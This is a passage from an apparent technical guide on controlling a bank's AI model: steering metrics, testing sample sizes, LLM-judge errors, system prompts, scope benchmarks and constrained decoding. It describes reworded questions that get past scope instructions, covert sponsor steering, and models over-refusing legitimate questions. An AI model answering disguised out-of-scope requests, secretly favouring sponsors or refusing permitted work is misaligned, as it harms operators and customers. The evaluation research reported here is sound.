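- The actual move is 0.4 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, so its length is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5.
- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
- Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.
- Side effects are 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The letter is almost as simple as the bank wanted, but it is now too chatty for a notice about debt. A test that measured only reading difficulty would have missed the change in tone.

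Chang and colleagues gave models 2,048 rewriting tasks, each requesting changes to three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They measured the attributes with fixed formulas instead of a model judge, whose mistakes could have affected the results. The models included several versions of GPT up to GPT-4.1 and the Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

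Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B. Side effects barely improved with size, and even the best model on this measure, again Llama-3.3-70B, had a median of 0.718.

Controlling attributes separately is difficult partly because some of them usually occur together. When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama-3.3-70B also made the text more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions, as a bank's request for simple but formal letters would.

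Better prompts helped mainly with calibration. For Llama-3.1-8B, making the instructions more specific, without warning against other changes, cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe. Generating four versions and keeping the best gave this small model a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 from a single attempt. The small model could therefore produce better answers but rarely did, and extra attempts were an inefficient way to find them, since doubling the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

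Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. This was a simpler test, with two attributes and one requested change at a time. The average results were:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
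| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by 60 per cent but did not reduce side effects. The untrained model's side-effect figure is misleadingly low because the model copied the original text in 13.2 per cent of cases. Since a control that does nothing has no side effects, the bank needs figures for both steering error and side effects.

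Chang and colleagues also say that the trained model could adjust difficulty and formality more independently. Before training, side effects were 0.114 higher when a request moved the two in opposite directions than when it moved them together. After training, the gap was 0.005, mostly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests that moved the two together. For requests that moved them in opposite directions, side effects fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

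### How many tests does a claim of reliability need?

For the ban on recommendations, the bank cares less about average distances than about how often the assistant breaks the rule. Suppose it asks 300 independent questions about investments and finds no recommendations in the answers. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The bank can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. GenCtrl's sampling bound gives almost the same sample size, requiring 299 samples for N = 1, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

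An assistant that answers 10,000 investment questions a day could pass this test and still make nearly 100 forbidden recommendations a day. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure are evidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. It takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that the assistant fails less than once in 1,000 answers, and about 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000.

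If the assistant makes one recommendation in 300 answers, the bank can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6 per cent. To claim a rate below 1 per cent, it would have needed 473 tests with no more than one failure. If the bank fixes the fault and repeats the same 300 questions, a clean result is much weaker evidence, because it has now adjusted the assistant to those questions.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of "Which fund should I buy?" are closer to one test than to 300. Only conversations that contain a complaint can test the ombudsman rule. If one in 20 contains a complaint, the bank has to go through about 6,000 ordinary conversations to find 300 it can use. Deliberate attacks need their own tests, because an attacker looks for the 1 per cent of wordings that work. After a change of model or system prompt, the old results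 no longer apply directly.

### Errors by model judges

Checking 3,000 answers for investment recommendations takes judgement, and people are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use another language model as the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the judge's mistakes distort the result. Let q₁ be the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects. If the true share of acceptable answers is θ, the judge will on average report:

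p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

Lee and colleagues use q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 as an illustration. If 99 per cent of the bank's answers follow the rule, this judge will approve 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 = 89.4 per cent of all answers and report violations in the other 10.6 per cent, when the true violation rate is 1 per cent. The same judge overrates a bad assistant. If only half of the answers follow the rule, it will approve 60 per cent.

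The bank can correct for this by turning the formula round:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Estimating q₀ and q₁ requires people to label some answers that the judge has also scored. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels narrow the corrected figure to a range of 10 percentage points, which is far too wide to confirm a failure rate of 1 per cent. If an assistant complies 99 per cent of the time and half of the 200 labelled answers are acceptable, their variance formula gives a margin of about 10 points either way.

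Using the human labels directly can be better than relying on a model as a judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the judges was accurate enough to beat a direct estimate from the same number of human labels, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that, when comparing two assistants, correcting the judge's scores with the same error rates for both can point to the wrong winner with high apparent confidence. This can happen when the judge's error rates differ between the assistants, so the bank should label a sample of answers from each.

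A newer judge can also change the scores when the answers stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions of judges from two model families. Only two showed a robust difference, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. Stronger judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when two answers swapped places.

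Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote hardly improved accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B went from 46.3 per cent with one vote to 48.2 per cent with five. The Qwen3 judges tended to repeat their mistakes, with a correlation between errors of at least 0.94. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

### Undisclosed controls

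A tester at the bank knows which controls the bank has switched on, but customers don't, and the bank itself may not know what its provider has added. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes "probability placement", in which an apparently neutral assistant favours a sponsor's product without disclosing it. The paper is conceptual and presents no evidence that any major provider does this.

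Suppose a model is about to name a savings account, and we want to raise the probability that it picks the bank's own from 0.30 to 0.50. Adding log(0.50/0.30) = 0.51 to the logit for that account and log(0.50/0.70) = −0.34 to the logits for the others does this. In general, adding log(Q/P) to each token's logit turns the model's distribution P into any other distribution Q, provided that Q uses only tokens P allows. Another model could have learned Q in training and would produce the same text without steering. Camargo shows that nobody can distinguish the two systems by their outputs alone.

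An outsider may still detect that an assistant favours something. Camargo suggests asking the assistant many times to compare two brands, in both orders, and checking whether one keeps winning. A tester who has an unsteered version for comparison can easily find large shifts. About 90 answers from each version give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 30 to 33 per cent as reliably takes about 3,800 answers from each.

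Finding the cause requires access to the system itself. Camargo proposes that providers run their models on secure hardware that signs a record of the weights, steering rules, sampling settings and code in use at a given time. An auditor could then confirm that the provider had used the rules it declared, but would still have to judge whether those rules were fair. If a customer complained in June about an answer from March, the bank could use the same record to check which rules had applied.

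## How far do written instructions go?

Most operators start with written instructions because these work with any model that accepts text and are quick to change. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes how xAI edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok several times in one week of July 2025. But models aren't guaranteed to follow written instructions, and *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) classes policies in the prompt as "Pretty Please" enforcement.

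### How instructions affect the output

The model calculates each next-token distribution from text that includes the system prompt, so the instruction "never recommend an investment" lowers the probability of continuations such as "you should buy".

Developers strengthen this effect by training models to give some instructions priority over others. In the usual ranking, which Neumann and colleagues describe, the system prompt comes first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and finally the results of tools such as web searches. The developer's rules rank above even the system prompt, and the bank can't override them. However, the ranking is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the model checks the finished answer against the system prompt.

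The bank can also add worked examples, each with a sample question and a good answer, to show a boundary that is hard to describe. In Cheng and colleagues' formality experiments, five examples were enough for two small models to cover the full range of formality.

If the bank's policy manual is too long for the prompt, software can search it for the passages closest to the customer's message and insert only those. But if the search misses a passage, the rule in it never reaches the model. For example, "I've been on hold for forty minutes" may not match the section on complaints. Rules that always apply therefore belong in the system prompt. A passage inserted as a tool result also has the lowest priority of any text in the prompt.

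A model given the right passage may still not follow it closely. In *Alignment Studio* (2024), IBM researchers compared two versions of a model, one of them fine-tuned on the company's conduct guidelines. Both could retrieve passages from the guidelines, but the fine-tuned version answered a question about buying software more faithfully. This is a single example from a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference would be today.

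### A vague and a precise version of one rule

"Explain investments, but never recommend one" leaves the model to decide what counts as a recommendation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, distinguish three levels of clarity. A vague prompt names a priority, an explicit prompt states when the rule applies, and an explicit prompt with a fallback also tells the model what to do when it is unsure. With a fallback, the bank's rule might read:

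> You may state facts about an investment, such as its charges, past returns and risk category. Do not state or imply that an investment is good, bad or suitable, for this customer or for people like them. This includes hints, rankings and made-up examples. For example, you may say "This fund fell 12 per cent last year", but not "This fund has fallen far enough to be worth a look". If a customer asks what to buy, explain that you cannot recommend investments, and offer the facts instead. If you are unsure whether a sentence is a recommendation, leave it out.

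This version settles cases that two compliance officers might otherwise judge differently, and testers can use it to mark the answers.

The layout of the instructions can also matter. In a small test reported in Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, rewriting a policy as short steps with yes-or-no decisions reduced the number of tasks that GPT-5-mini failed in both attempts from six to three.

An operator can also change the prompt during the conversation. *Beyond IVR* (2026) compares a fixed prompt for customer support with prompts that change as the customer moves through a workflow. GPT-4o scored 0.564 with the fixed prompt and 0.717 with the changing ones. The bank could add its ombudsman rule to the prompt only after other software has recognised a complaint. The rule would then fail whenever that software missed one.

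### A test of scope instructions

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep to a stated scope. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it could and could not do, how to resist manipulation and what to reply to out-of-scope requests. The prompts also contained examples, so they were much closer to the precise version of the bank's rule than to the vague one.

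In each language, every assistant received three kinds of question:

- 50 in-scope questions, written by ChatGPT-5 and checked by three people
- 3,351 plain out-of-scope questions, taken from a standard set of factual exam questions
- the same 3,351 questions, reworded by a Llama model to look like part of the assistant's job

The rewording was meant to change a question's appearance but not its meaning. A second model classified 98.55 per cent of the reworded questions as keeping the original content.

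The researchers ran the test in English, Chinese and Hindi on 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and tested six closed models in English. The overall score combines the acceptance rate for in-scope questions, A, with the average of the two refusal rates, R:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62 per cent of in-scope questions in English. It refused 69.73 per cent of the plain out-of-scope questions but only 4.21 per cent of the reworded ones:

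R = (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97

score = 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93

A model that accepts every question scores zero, as does one that refuses every question. A model that refuses half of all questions at random scores 50. Llama-3.3 70B was therefore only slightly better than chance by this measure, even though customers with ordinary questions would have noticed nothing wrong.

| Model | In-scope accepted (%) | Plain out-of-scope refused (%) | Reworded out-of-scope refused (%) | Score |
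|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |

On average, the 12 open models in the main comparison refused about 70 per cent of plain questions and 26 per cent of reworded ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern and answered most of the plain exam questions.

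A model can score well overall and still have problems that matter to the bank. Mistral 24B had the best score of the open models in that comparison, but it rejected more than a quarter of legitimate questions. The score also gives plain and reworded questions equal weight, even though few of the bank's customers are likely to disguise a request.

Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated remain highly unsafe for this purpose, which is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Still, Claude Opus 4.1 answered about one in 21 of the reworded questions, and they found a further rewording that got past some of the leading closed models.

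One failure can also lead to others. As the human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B at first refused 99.60 per cent of plain out-of-scope questions and 68.92 per cent of reworded ones. After it answered one reworded question, those rates fell to 52.99 and 2.79 per cent. The earlier answer was now part of the text the model was continuing, which probably made another such answer more likely. Gemma-3 27B refused plain questions as reliably as before, but its refusal rate for reworded ones fell from 74.16 to 23.28 per cent.

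### Restating the policy or the question

Lei and colleagues tried to repair these failures with a short instruction after the customer's message. One version told the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. The other asked it to rewrite the question in its simplest form before responding, which removes much of the disguise. The results in English were:

| Model | Added instruction | In-scope accepted (%) | Reworded out-of-scope refused (%) | Score |
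|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 99.62 | 4.21 | 53.92 |
| | Simplify the question | 91.43 | 37.09 | 77.25 |
| | Return to the policy | 98.29 | 85.43 | 94.99 |
| GPT-5 | None | 99.05 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| | Simplify the question | 98.40 | 74.52 | 92.17 |
| | Return to the policy | 98.19 | 73.36 | 91.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None | 96.67 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
| | Simplify the question | 81.93 | 70.56 | 83.57 |
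| | Return to the policy | 56.57 | 93.81 | 71.44 |

For Llama-3.3 70B, a one-sentence reminder raised the score by 41 points, more than any gain the researchers achieved by changing activations. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse over 40 per cent of legitimate questions. With Mistral 24B, it raised acceptance of in-scope questions from 73.14 to 79.65 per cent in English but cut it from 75.43 to 30.48 per cent in Chinese. The bank would therefore have to test such a reminder on its own model, in every language its customers use.

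### Newer models

OffTopicEval tested models from 2025 or earlier. Later work has tested a related ability in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

More capable models are not necessarily easier to control. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models simulated security tests that allowed attacks on only certain targets. Models with almost the same ability differed considerably in how well they stayed within those limits. This was a pilot study, and its results for individual models are provisional. Permitted targets are also easier to define than permitted topics.

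Requests that involve several rules need separate tests. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks usually build each question from one policy. A good score on them therefore does not show that a chatbot can apply several rules together.

### More refusals or better judgement?

If a stricter prompt makes the bank's assistant refuse more requests for fund tips, the assistant may have become better at recognising such requests, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can separate these two explanations.

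Let H be the share of forbidden requests that the model refuses, and F the share of permitted requests that it refuses by mistake. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Two measures follow:

discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model tells the two kinds of request apart better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. Suppose the bank's assistant refuses 84 per cent of requests for recommendations and 16 per cent of legitimate questions, which gives d′ = 2 and c = 0. With a stricter prompt, it refuses 97.7 per cent of requests for recommendations but also 50 per cent of legitimate questions. c falls to −1 but d′ is still 2, so the assistant catches more violations only because it refuses more readily.

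Gupta and Tanwisuth applied these measures to 13 models. They wrote system prompts for eight priorities, such as refusing, asking for clarification or offering safe help, and expressed each priority at the three levels of clarity. They kept the requests the same while changing the system prompts.

Clearer prompts made the models refuse more. The average criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with explicit prompts and a fallback. Discriminability hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41), and the differences were not statistically significant. A model with these averages would refuse 75 per cent of unsafe requests and 4.6 per cent of safe ones under a vague prompt. Under an explicit prompt with a fallback, it would refuse 80 per cent of unsafe requests and 5.8 per cent of safe ones.

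The choice of model affected discriminability (d′) much more than the choice of prompt. Average d′ was 2.46 for prompts that emphasised answering and 2.25 for those that emphasised evidence, but the direction of such differences varied between models. By contrast, all 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering.

By the same formulas, the reminder to return to the policy affected two models differently in Lei and colleagues' experiment. For reworded questions, it raised d′ from 0.94 to 3.17 in Llama-3.3 70B, so the model became much better at telling them apart from legitimate ones. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, d′ rose only from 1.51 to 1.70 while c fell from 1.08 to −0.69, so the model mainly became more cautious. Prompts can therefore improve discrimination substantially, even if Gupta and Tanwisuth found little effect on average.

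Their study was about dangerous requests, which models have been trained to recognise, rather than a company's own rules. A precise definition might help more with "recommendation", which the bank uses in its own way. The evidence on the newest models is also limited, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 different requests. A small Llama model classified the responses, and a person who checked 105 of the responses from these three models agreed with the final label for 68.6 per cent of them.

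Prompts can also change what a model does instead of answering. Models asked for clarification in 47.4 per cent of responses when instructed to do so, against 32.3 per cent under the other prompts. Instructions to offer safe help raised the share of responses that did so from 2.77 to 6.75 per cent. The bank may benefit more from an assistant that asks "Do you want the fund's charges or its past returns?" than from one that refuses more often.

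### What system prompts change inside a model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, examined how system prompts affect a model's activations. They gave 17 open models the same 100 questions with and without each of 20 system prompts. They compared the two sets of activations at every layer, using a similarity measure from 0 to 1, and counted a layer as changed if the average similarity fell below 0.95.

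In the 14 smaller models, the average share of changed layers depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of system prompt | Layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal instructions | 4.9% |

The difference between safety prompts and minimal instructions was not statistically significant. Larger models showed a similar pattern. In Llama-3.1-70B, persona prompts changed 81.5 per cent of layers, while safety prompts changed 9.1 per cent.

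In the smaller models, a simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the activations at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8 per cent. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions but make little use of them, which they think explains why users can so often get around them.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the measurements themselves. Usama and Chang cite earlier research which found that a small change in activations can be enough to turn an answer into a refusal. A prompt that removed all restrictions changed almost the same layers by almost the same amounts as the safety prompts did, but their measure captures only the size of a change, not its direction. Their main measure of behaviour was how much the wording of answers varied between prompts, which does not show whether the models obeyed. The safety prompts were also very short,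 averaging 15 tokens.

For the bank, the results suggest that the model may process "write for a general reader" and "never recommend an investment" quite differently, so the model following the style rule is poor evidence that it will follow the investment rule.

### Naming the forbidden subject

If the bank lists competitors' names in the system prompt to ban them, the model could become more likely to produce them, because the names are now part of the text it is continuing.

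Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". Rana first measured the probability P₀ that the model would give the expected word, then told it not to use that word and sampled 16 answers per prompt. When P₀ was below 0.2, the model used the forbidden word in 5 per cent of answers. When P₀ was at least 0.8, it did so in 44 per cent. A fitted curve summarises the relationship:

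probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

At P₀ = 0.1 this gives about 6 per cent, and at P₀ = 0.9 about 39 per cent. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve. In the bank's case, a question about opening hours does little to prompt a banned answer, but "Which bank has a black horse as its logo?" points strongly to Lloyds.

In most failures, the instruction made the forbidden word less likely, but not by enough. Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the instruction cut the word's probability by an average of 0.90 when the model obeyed and only 0.19 when it failed. It raised the probability in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes. Rana finds that naming a word can backfire, but this is not the usual cause of failure. The experiment used one fairly small model and forced it to answer in a single word, which left it little room to avoid the forbidden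 one.

The surrounding text also affects how well a ban works. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a forbidden concept tended to rebound immediately after the instruction. Longer or related text after the instruction strengthened the rebound, while repetition helped to suppress the concept. A long conversation about rival mortgages could therefore weaken the bank's ban.

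*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that concepts were easiest to recover from the model's activations after an ordinary mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress them, and much harder when the text did not contain them. The paper did not consistently support the strongest version of the "white bear" idea, that forbidding a subject makes it more prominent than mentioning it normally.

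The last comparison is the relevant one for the bank, however, because it has to choose whether to name its competitors in its instructions. It could write "Discuss only this bank's products. If a customer asks about another provider, explain that you cannot help with that" and keep the list of names for a program that checks the finished answer. Rana also suggests writing instructions that avoid the forbidden word, and filtering the output in the hardest cases.

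### Automatic prompt improvement

Since the best wording varies between models and is hard to predict, developers increasingly use software to search for it. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a guide to one such tool, describes a simple loop:

1. The model works through a set of examples, and a scoring program marks each result.
2. A second model reads the results and scores, and proposes new instructions.
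3. The first model tries the new instructions, and the software keeps those that score best.

The loop repeats until the budget runs out. For the bank, the second model might detect that the assistant avoided direct recommendations but called one fund "popular with careful savers". It could then add a rule against indirect praise. The weights stay the same, and a compliance officer can read the new prompt before anyone uses it.

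In DSPy's example, a program that writes haiku, the loop raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 78.1 to 90.1 per cent. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 82.4 per cent, but with an unoptimised prompt. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, warn that comparing models on one fixed prompt can mislead, because companies usually adapt the prompt to each model.

The method behind this loop, GEPA, is an alternative to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning often needs thousands of scored attempts, partly because a score alone does not show what went wrong. *GEPA*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, argues that models can learn more from a written analysis of their attempts and reports that this approach can outperform reinforcement learning.

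The two approaches can also work together. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), at Google Research, used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write prompts for a larger one, whose weights stayed fixed. The small model learned from scores and written criticism. An operator could use this method with a closed model, but would still have to train and maintain the small one.

More examples do not necessarily produce a better prompt. *Optimizing GEPA for production*, by Decagon, a company that sells customer-service assistants, reports the best result with 20 examples. In its tests, a run on 500 examples cost ten times as much as a run on 50, made the prompt 75 per cent longer and reduced performance by 2 per cent. The model that proposes changes to the prompt also has to be capable enough. GPT-4o-mini left the original prompt almost unchanged, while every leading model that Decagon tried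 improved it.

The bank would need a reliable way to score answers, just as it would for fine-tuning. If the scoring program misses indirect recommendations, the loop may favour prompts that produce them. The bank would also have to keep some test questions out of the loop, because the software can produce a prompt that works well only on the questions used there.

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) shows how much this approach might save in banking. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's typical failures and, in one configuration, sent difficult cases to a larger model. Three budget settings were tested on tasks held back from the optimisation. The cost figures cover running the models but not the developers' time, which could outweigh the savings for a bank with little traffic. The method also depends on telling successful runs from failed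 ones, which is easier for blocking a lost card than for explaining a fund without recommending it.

For some narrow tasks, fine-tuning still has a clear advantage. Airbnb needed a model to check large volumes of content against its policy on transparent pricing and return each result within 200 milliseconds. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha report that a small fine-tuned model matched the quality of leading general models in under 100 milliseconds, at about 1 per cent of the cost. They compare prompting to a school exercise in which pupils write instructions for making a sandwich and the teacher follows them too literally. But Airbnb's model only had to classify text, whereas the bank's assistant has to write answers to whatever its customers ask.

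## Can rules be enforced while the text is being generated?

Constrained decoding removes or reweights possible tokens before the software picks one. It can make a forbidden answer impossible, whereas a written instruction only makes it less likely. It works very well for rules about form, such as the layout of the bank's complaint record, but much less well for rules about meaning, such as the ban on recommending investments.

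### Hard constraints and the complaint record

Suppose the bank's software requires each complaint to be in JSON, a text format for structured data, with a date, a product, a category and a one-line summary. The bank writes a schema that lists these fields and the values each one may hold. For example, the category must be "fees", "fraud", "service" or "other".

At each step, the decoding software compares the text so far with the schema and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record. It gives every other token a probability of zero, which researchers call masking, and rescales the rest:

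q(x) = p(x) / Z if the schema allows token x, and 0 if it does not

Here Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose the model has reached the category field and gives "fees" a probability of 0.50, "charges" 0.30 and "fraud" 0.20. The schema does not list "charges", so Z is 0.70. The probability of "fees" rises to 0.71 and that of "fraud" to 0.29. At many positions, such as the punctuation between fields, the schema allows only one token.

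No completed record can break the schema, whatever the customer writes, but the model may fail to complete a record. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that models working under a JSON schema, especially small ones, sometimes repeat themselves endlessly. The bank should therefore limit the length of each field and retry any record that runs out of space.

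The guarantee does not cover whether the record's content is correct, a problem that *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema". A schema can also hide a model's uncertainty. Without a schema, the model might have written "unclear" as the category, and an employee would have noticed. The bank can avoid this by adding "unclear" to the list of categories and sending those records to a person.

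The same technique can enforce the ban on competitors' names. The software blocks any token that would complete "Lloyds", no matter how the model splits the name into tokens. Like a word search, this misses indirect references to a competitor and blocks harmless uses of its name.

### Do format constraints make answers worse?

Developers have long suspected that models reason less well when answering in a fixed format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated two possible causes, the instruction to use the format and the masking of tokens. They tested ten models on tasks in mathematics, science, logic and writing, using four output formats. In the six open-weight models, the instruction alone lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6 points.

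Three of the four closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and often did slightly better. Masking was still risky for one of them, GPT-5.4 nano. Its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points when the software enforced XML, another structured format, but by only 2.7 points when the prompt asked for it.

Separating the writing from the formatting helped. When Qwen3-8B wrote directly in the typesetting format LaTeX, its score for writing quality fell by 13.7 points from 51.5, compared with a fall of 6.1 points when it wrote freely and converted the text afterwards.

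In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair because the constrained and unconstrained models had different prompts or output formats. When they kept both the same, masking matched or improved accuracy. In one test, six Qwen models had to join the last letters of several names, and masking raised their accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Much of the benefit came from ruling out answers that could not be right, such as a word where the task required a number.

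They also prove that masking cannot make the right answer less likely, provided that the schema allows it. Masking divides the answer's probability by the Z at each step, and Z is never more than 1:

P(answer with masking) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

The proof assumes that the model has already finished its reasoning. A small model may need to write down intermediate steps, and a rigid schema can leave no suitable place for them, as *The Constraint Tax* points out. This might explain why other measurements look worse. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), masking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.2 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3 points.

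The bank should therefore measure accuracy with and without masking on the model it plans to use. It can also avoid most of the risk by letting the assistant handle the complaint in ordinary text, then using a second request to fill in the record from the conversation.

### Why masking distorts the output

In their proof, Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with unconstrained generation. A stricter comparison is with rejection sampling, which generates complete texts without a constraint and discards the invalid ones. The remaining texts follow the model's own distribution over valid texts, which masking does not preserve.

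Suppose the schema limits the complaint summary to eight words. The model starts 90 per cent of its summaries with "The", as in "The customer contacted us several times because…", and 1 per cent of these fit the limit. It starts the other 10 per cent with "Overdraft", and 90 per cent of these fit.

| First word | Probability | Chance of fitting | Both | Share of valid summaries | Share with masking |
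|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| Overdraft | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

Among the summaries that fit, 91 per cent start with "Overdraft". But with masking, the model still starts with "The" 90 per cent of the time, because a few short summaries begin that way and the software therefore doesn't block it. After the eighth word, the only token allowed is the closing quotation mark. The bank gets "The customer contacted us several times because her", which satisfies the schema but is useless.

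This does not contradict the proof. Without a constraint, 9 per cent of all summaries are valid and start with "Overdraft". Masking improves this only slightly, to 10 per cent, which is still far below 91 per cent.

The correct probability of a token depends on the model's chance h of finishing validly from each point, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows:

correct probability = p(token) × h(text + token) / h(text)

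For "Overdraft", this is 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.099 = 0.91. Calculating h exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is not feasible for a realistic schema. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that software using step-by-step masking, including the popular tools XGrammar and Outlines, samples from the distorted distribution instead.

The distortion can be large even with a tiny grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, in which a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0s. Of the 17 valid strings, 16 start with 1, and the model assigns all 17 equal probability. With masking, the model still generates 0 as the first digit half the time, so it produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17.

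Rejection sampling avoids the distortion, but in the summary example it would need about ten attempts for each valid result. Describing the schema in the prompt as well as enforcing it takes less computation and can reduce the distortion. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the distortion builds up when the allowed tokens have little probability at many steps. If the prompt asks for a summary of at most eight words, the model is already more likely to write a short one, so the mask removes less probability.

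### Soft constraints

For its plain-language rule, the bank cannot list the allowed tokens, but it can make plain words more likely. Bayes' rule gives the correct adjustment:

P(token | text, attribute) ∝ P(token | text) × P(attribute | text + token)

The first factor is the model's usual next-token probability. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the wanted attribute if this token comes next. Suppose the assistant has written "If you miss a payment, we may" and is choosing among three words:

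| Next word | Model's probability | Chance that the answer will be plain | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charge | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| levy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| impose | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The assistant can still write "levy", but only about a third as often. The bank can strengthen the effect by raising the second factor to a power. Squaring it would increase the probability of "charge" to 0.88.

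The formula for correcting a mask is the same rule with "fits the schema" as the attribute, and it has the same difficulty. The second factor describes a finished text that does not exist yet, so the software has to estimate that factor for every candidate token at every step.

### From PPLM to model arithmetic

Earlier methods differ mainly in how they make this estimate. PPLM (2020) used an attribute classifier to work out how to change the model's activations before it picked the next token. FUDGE (2021), which is closest to the formula, trained a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished versions would have the attribute.

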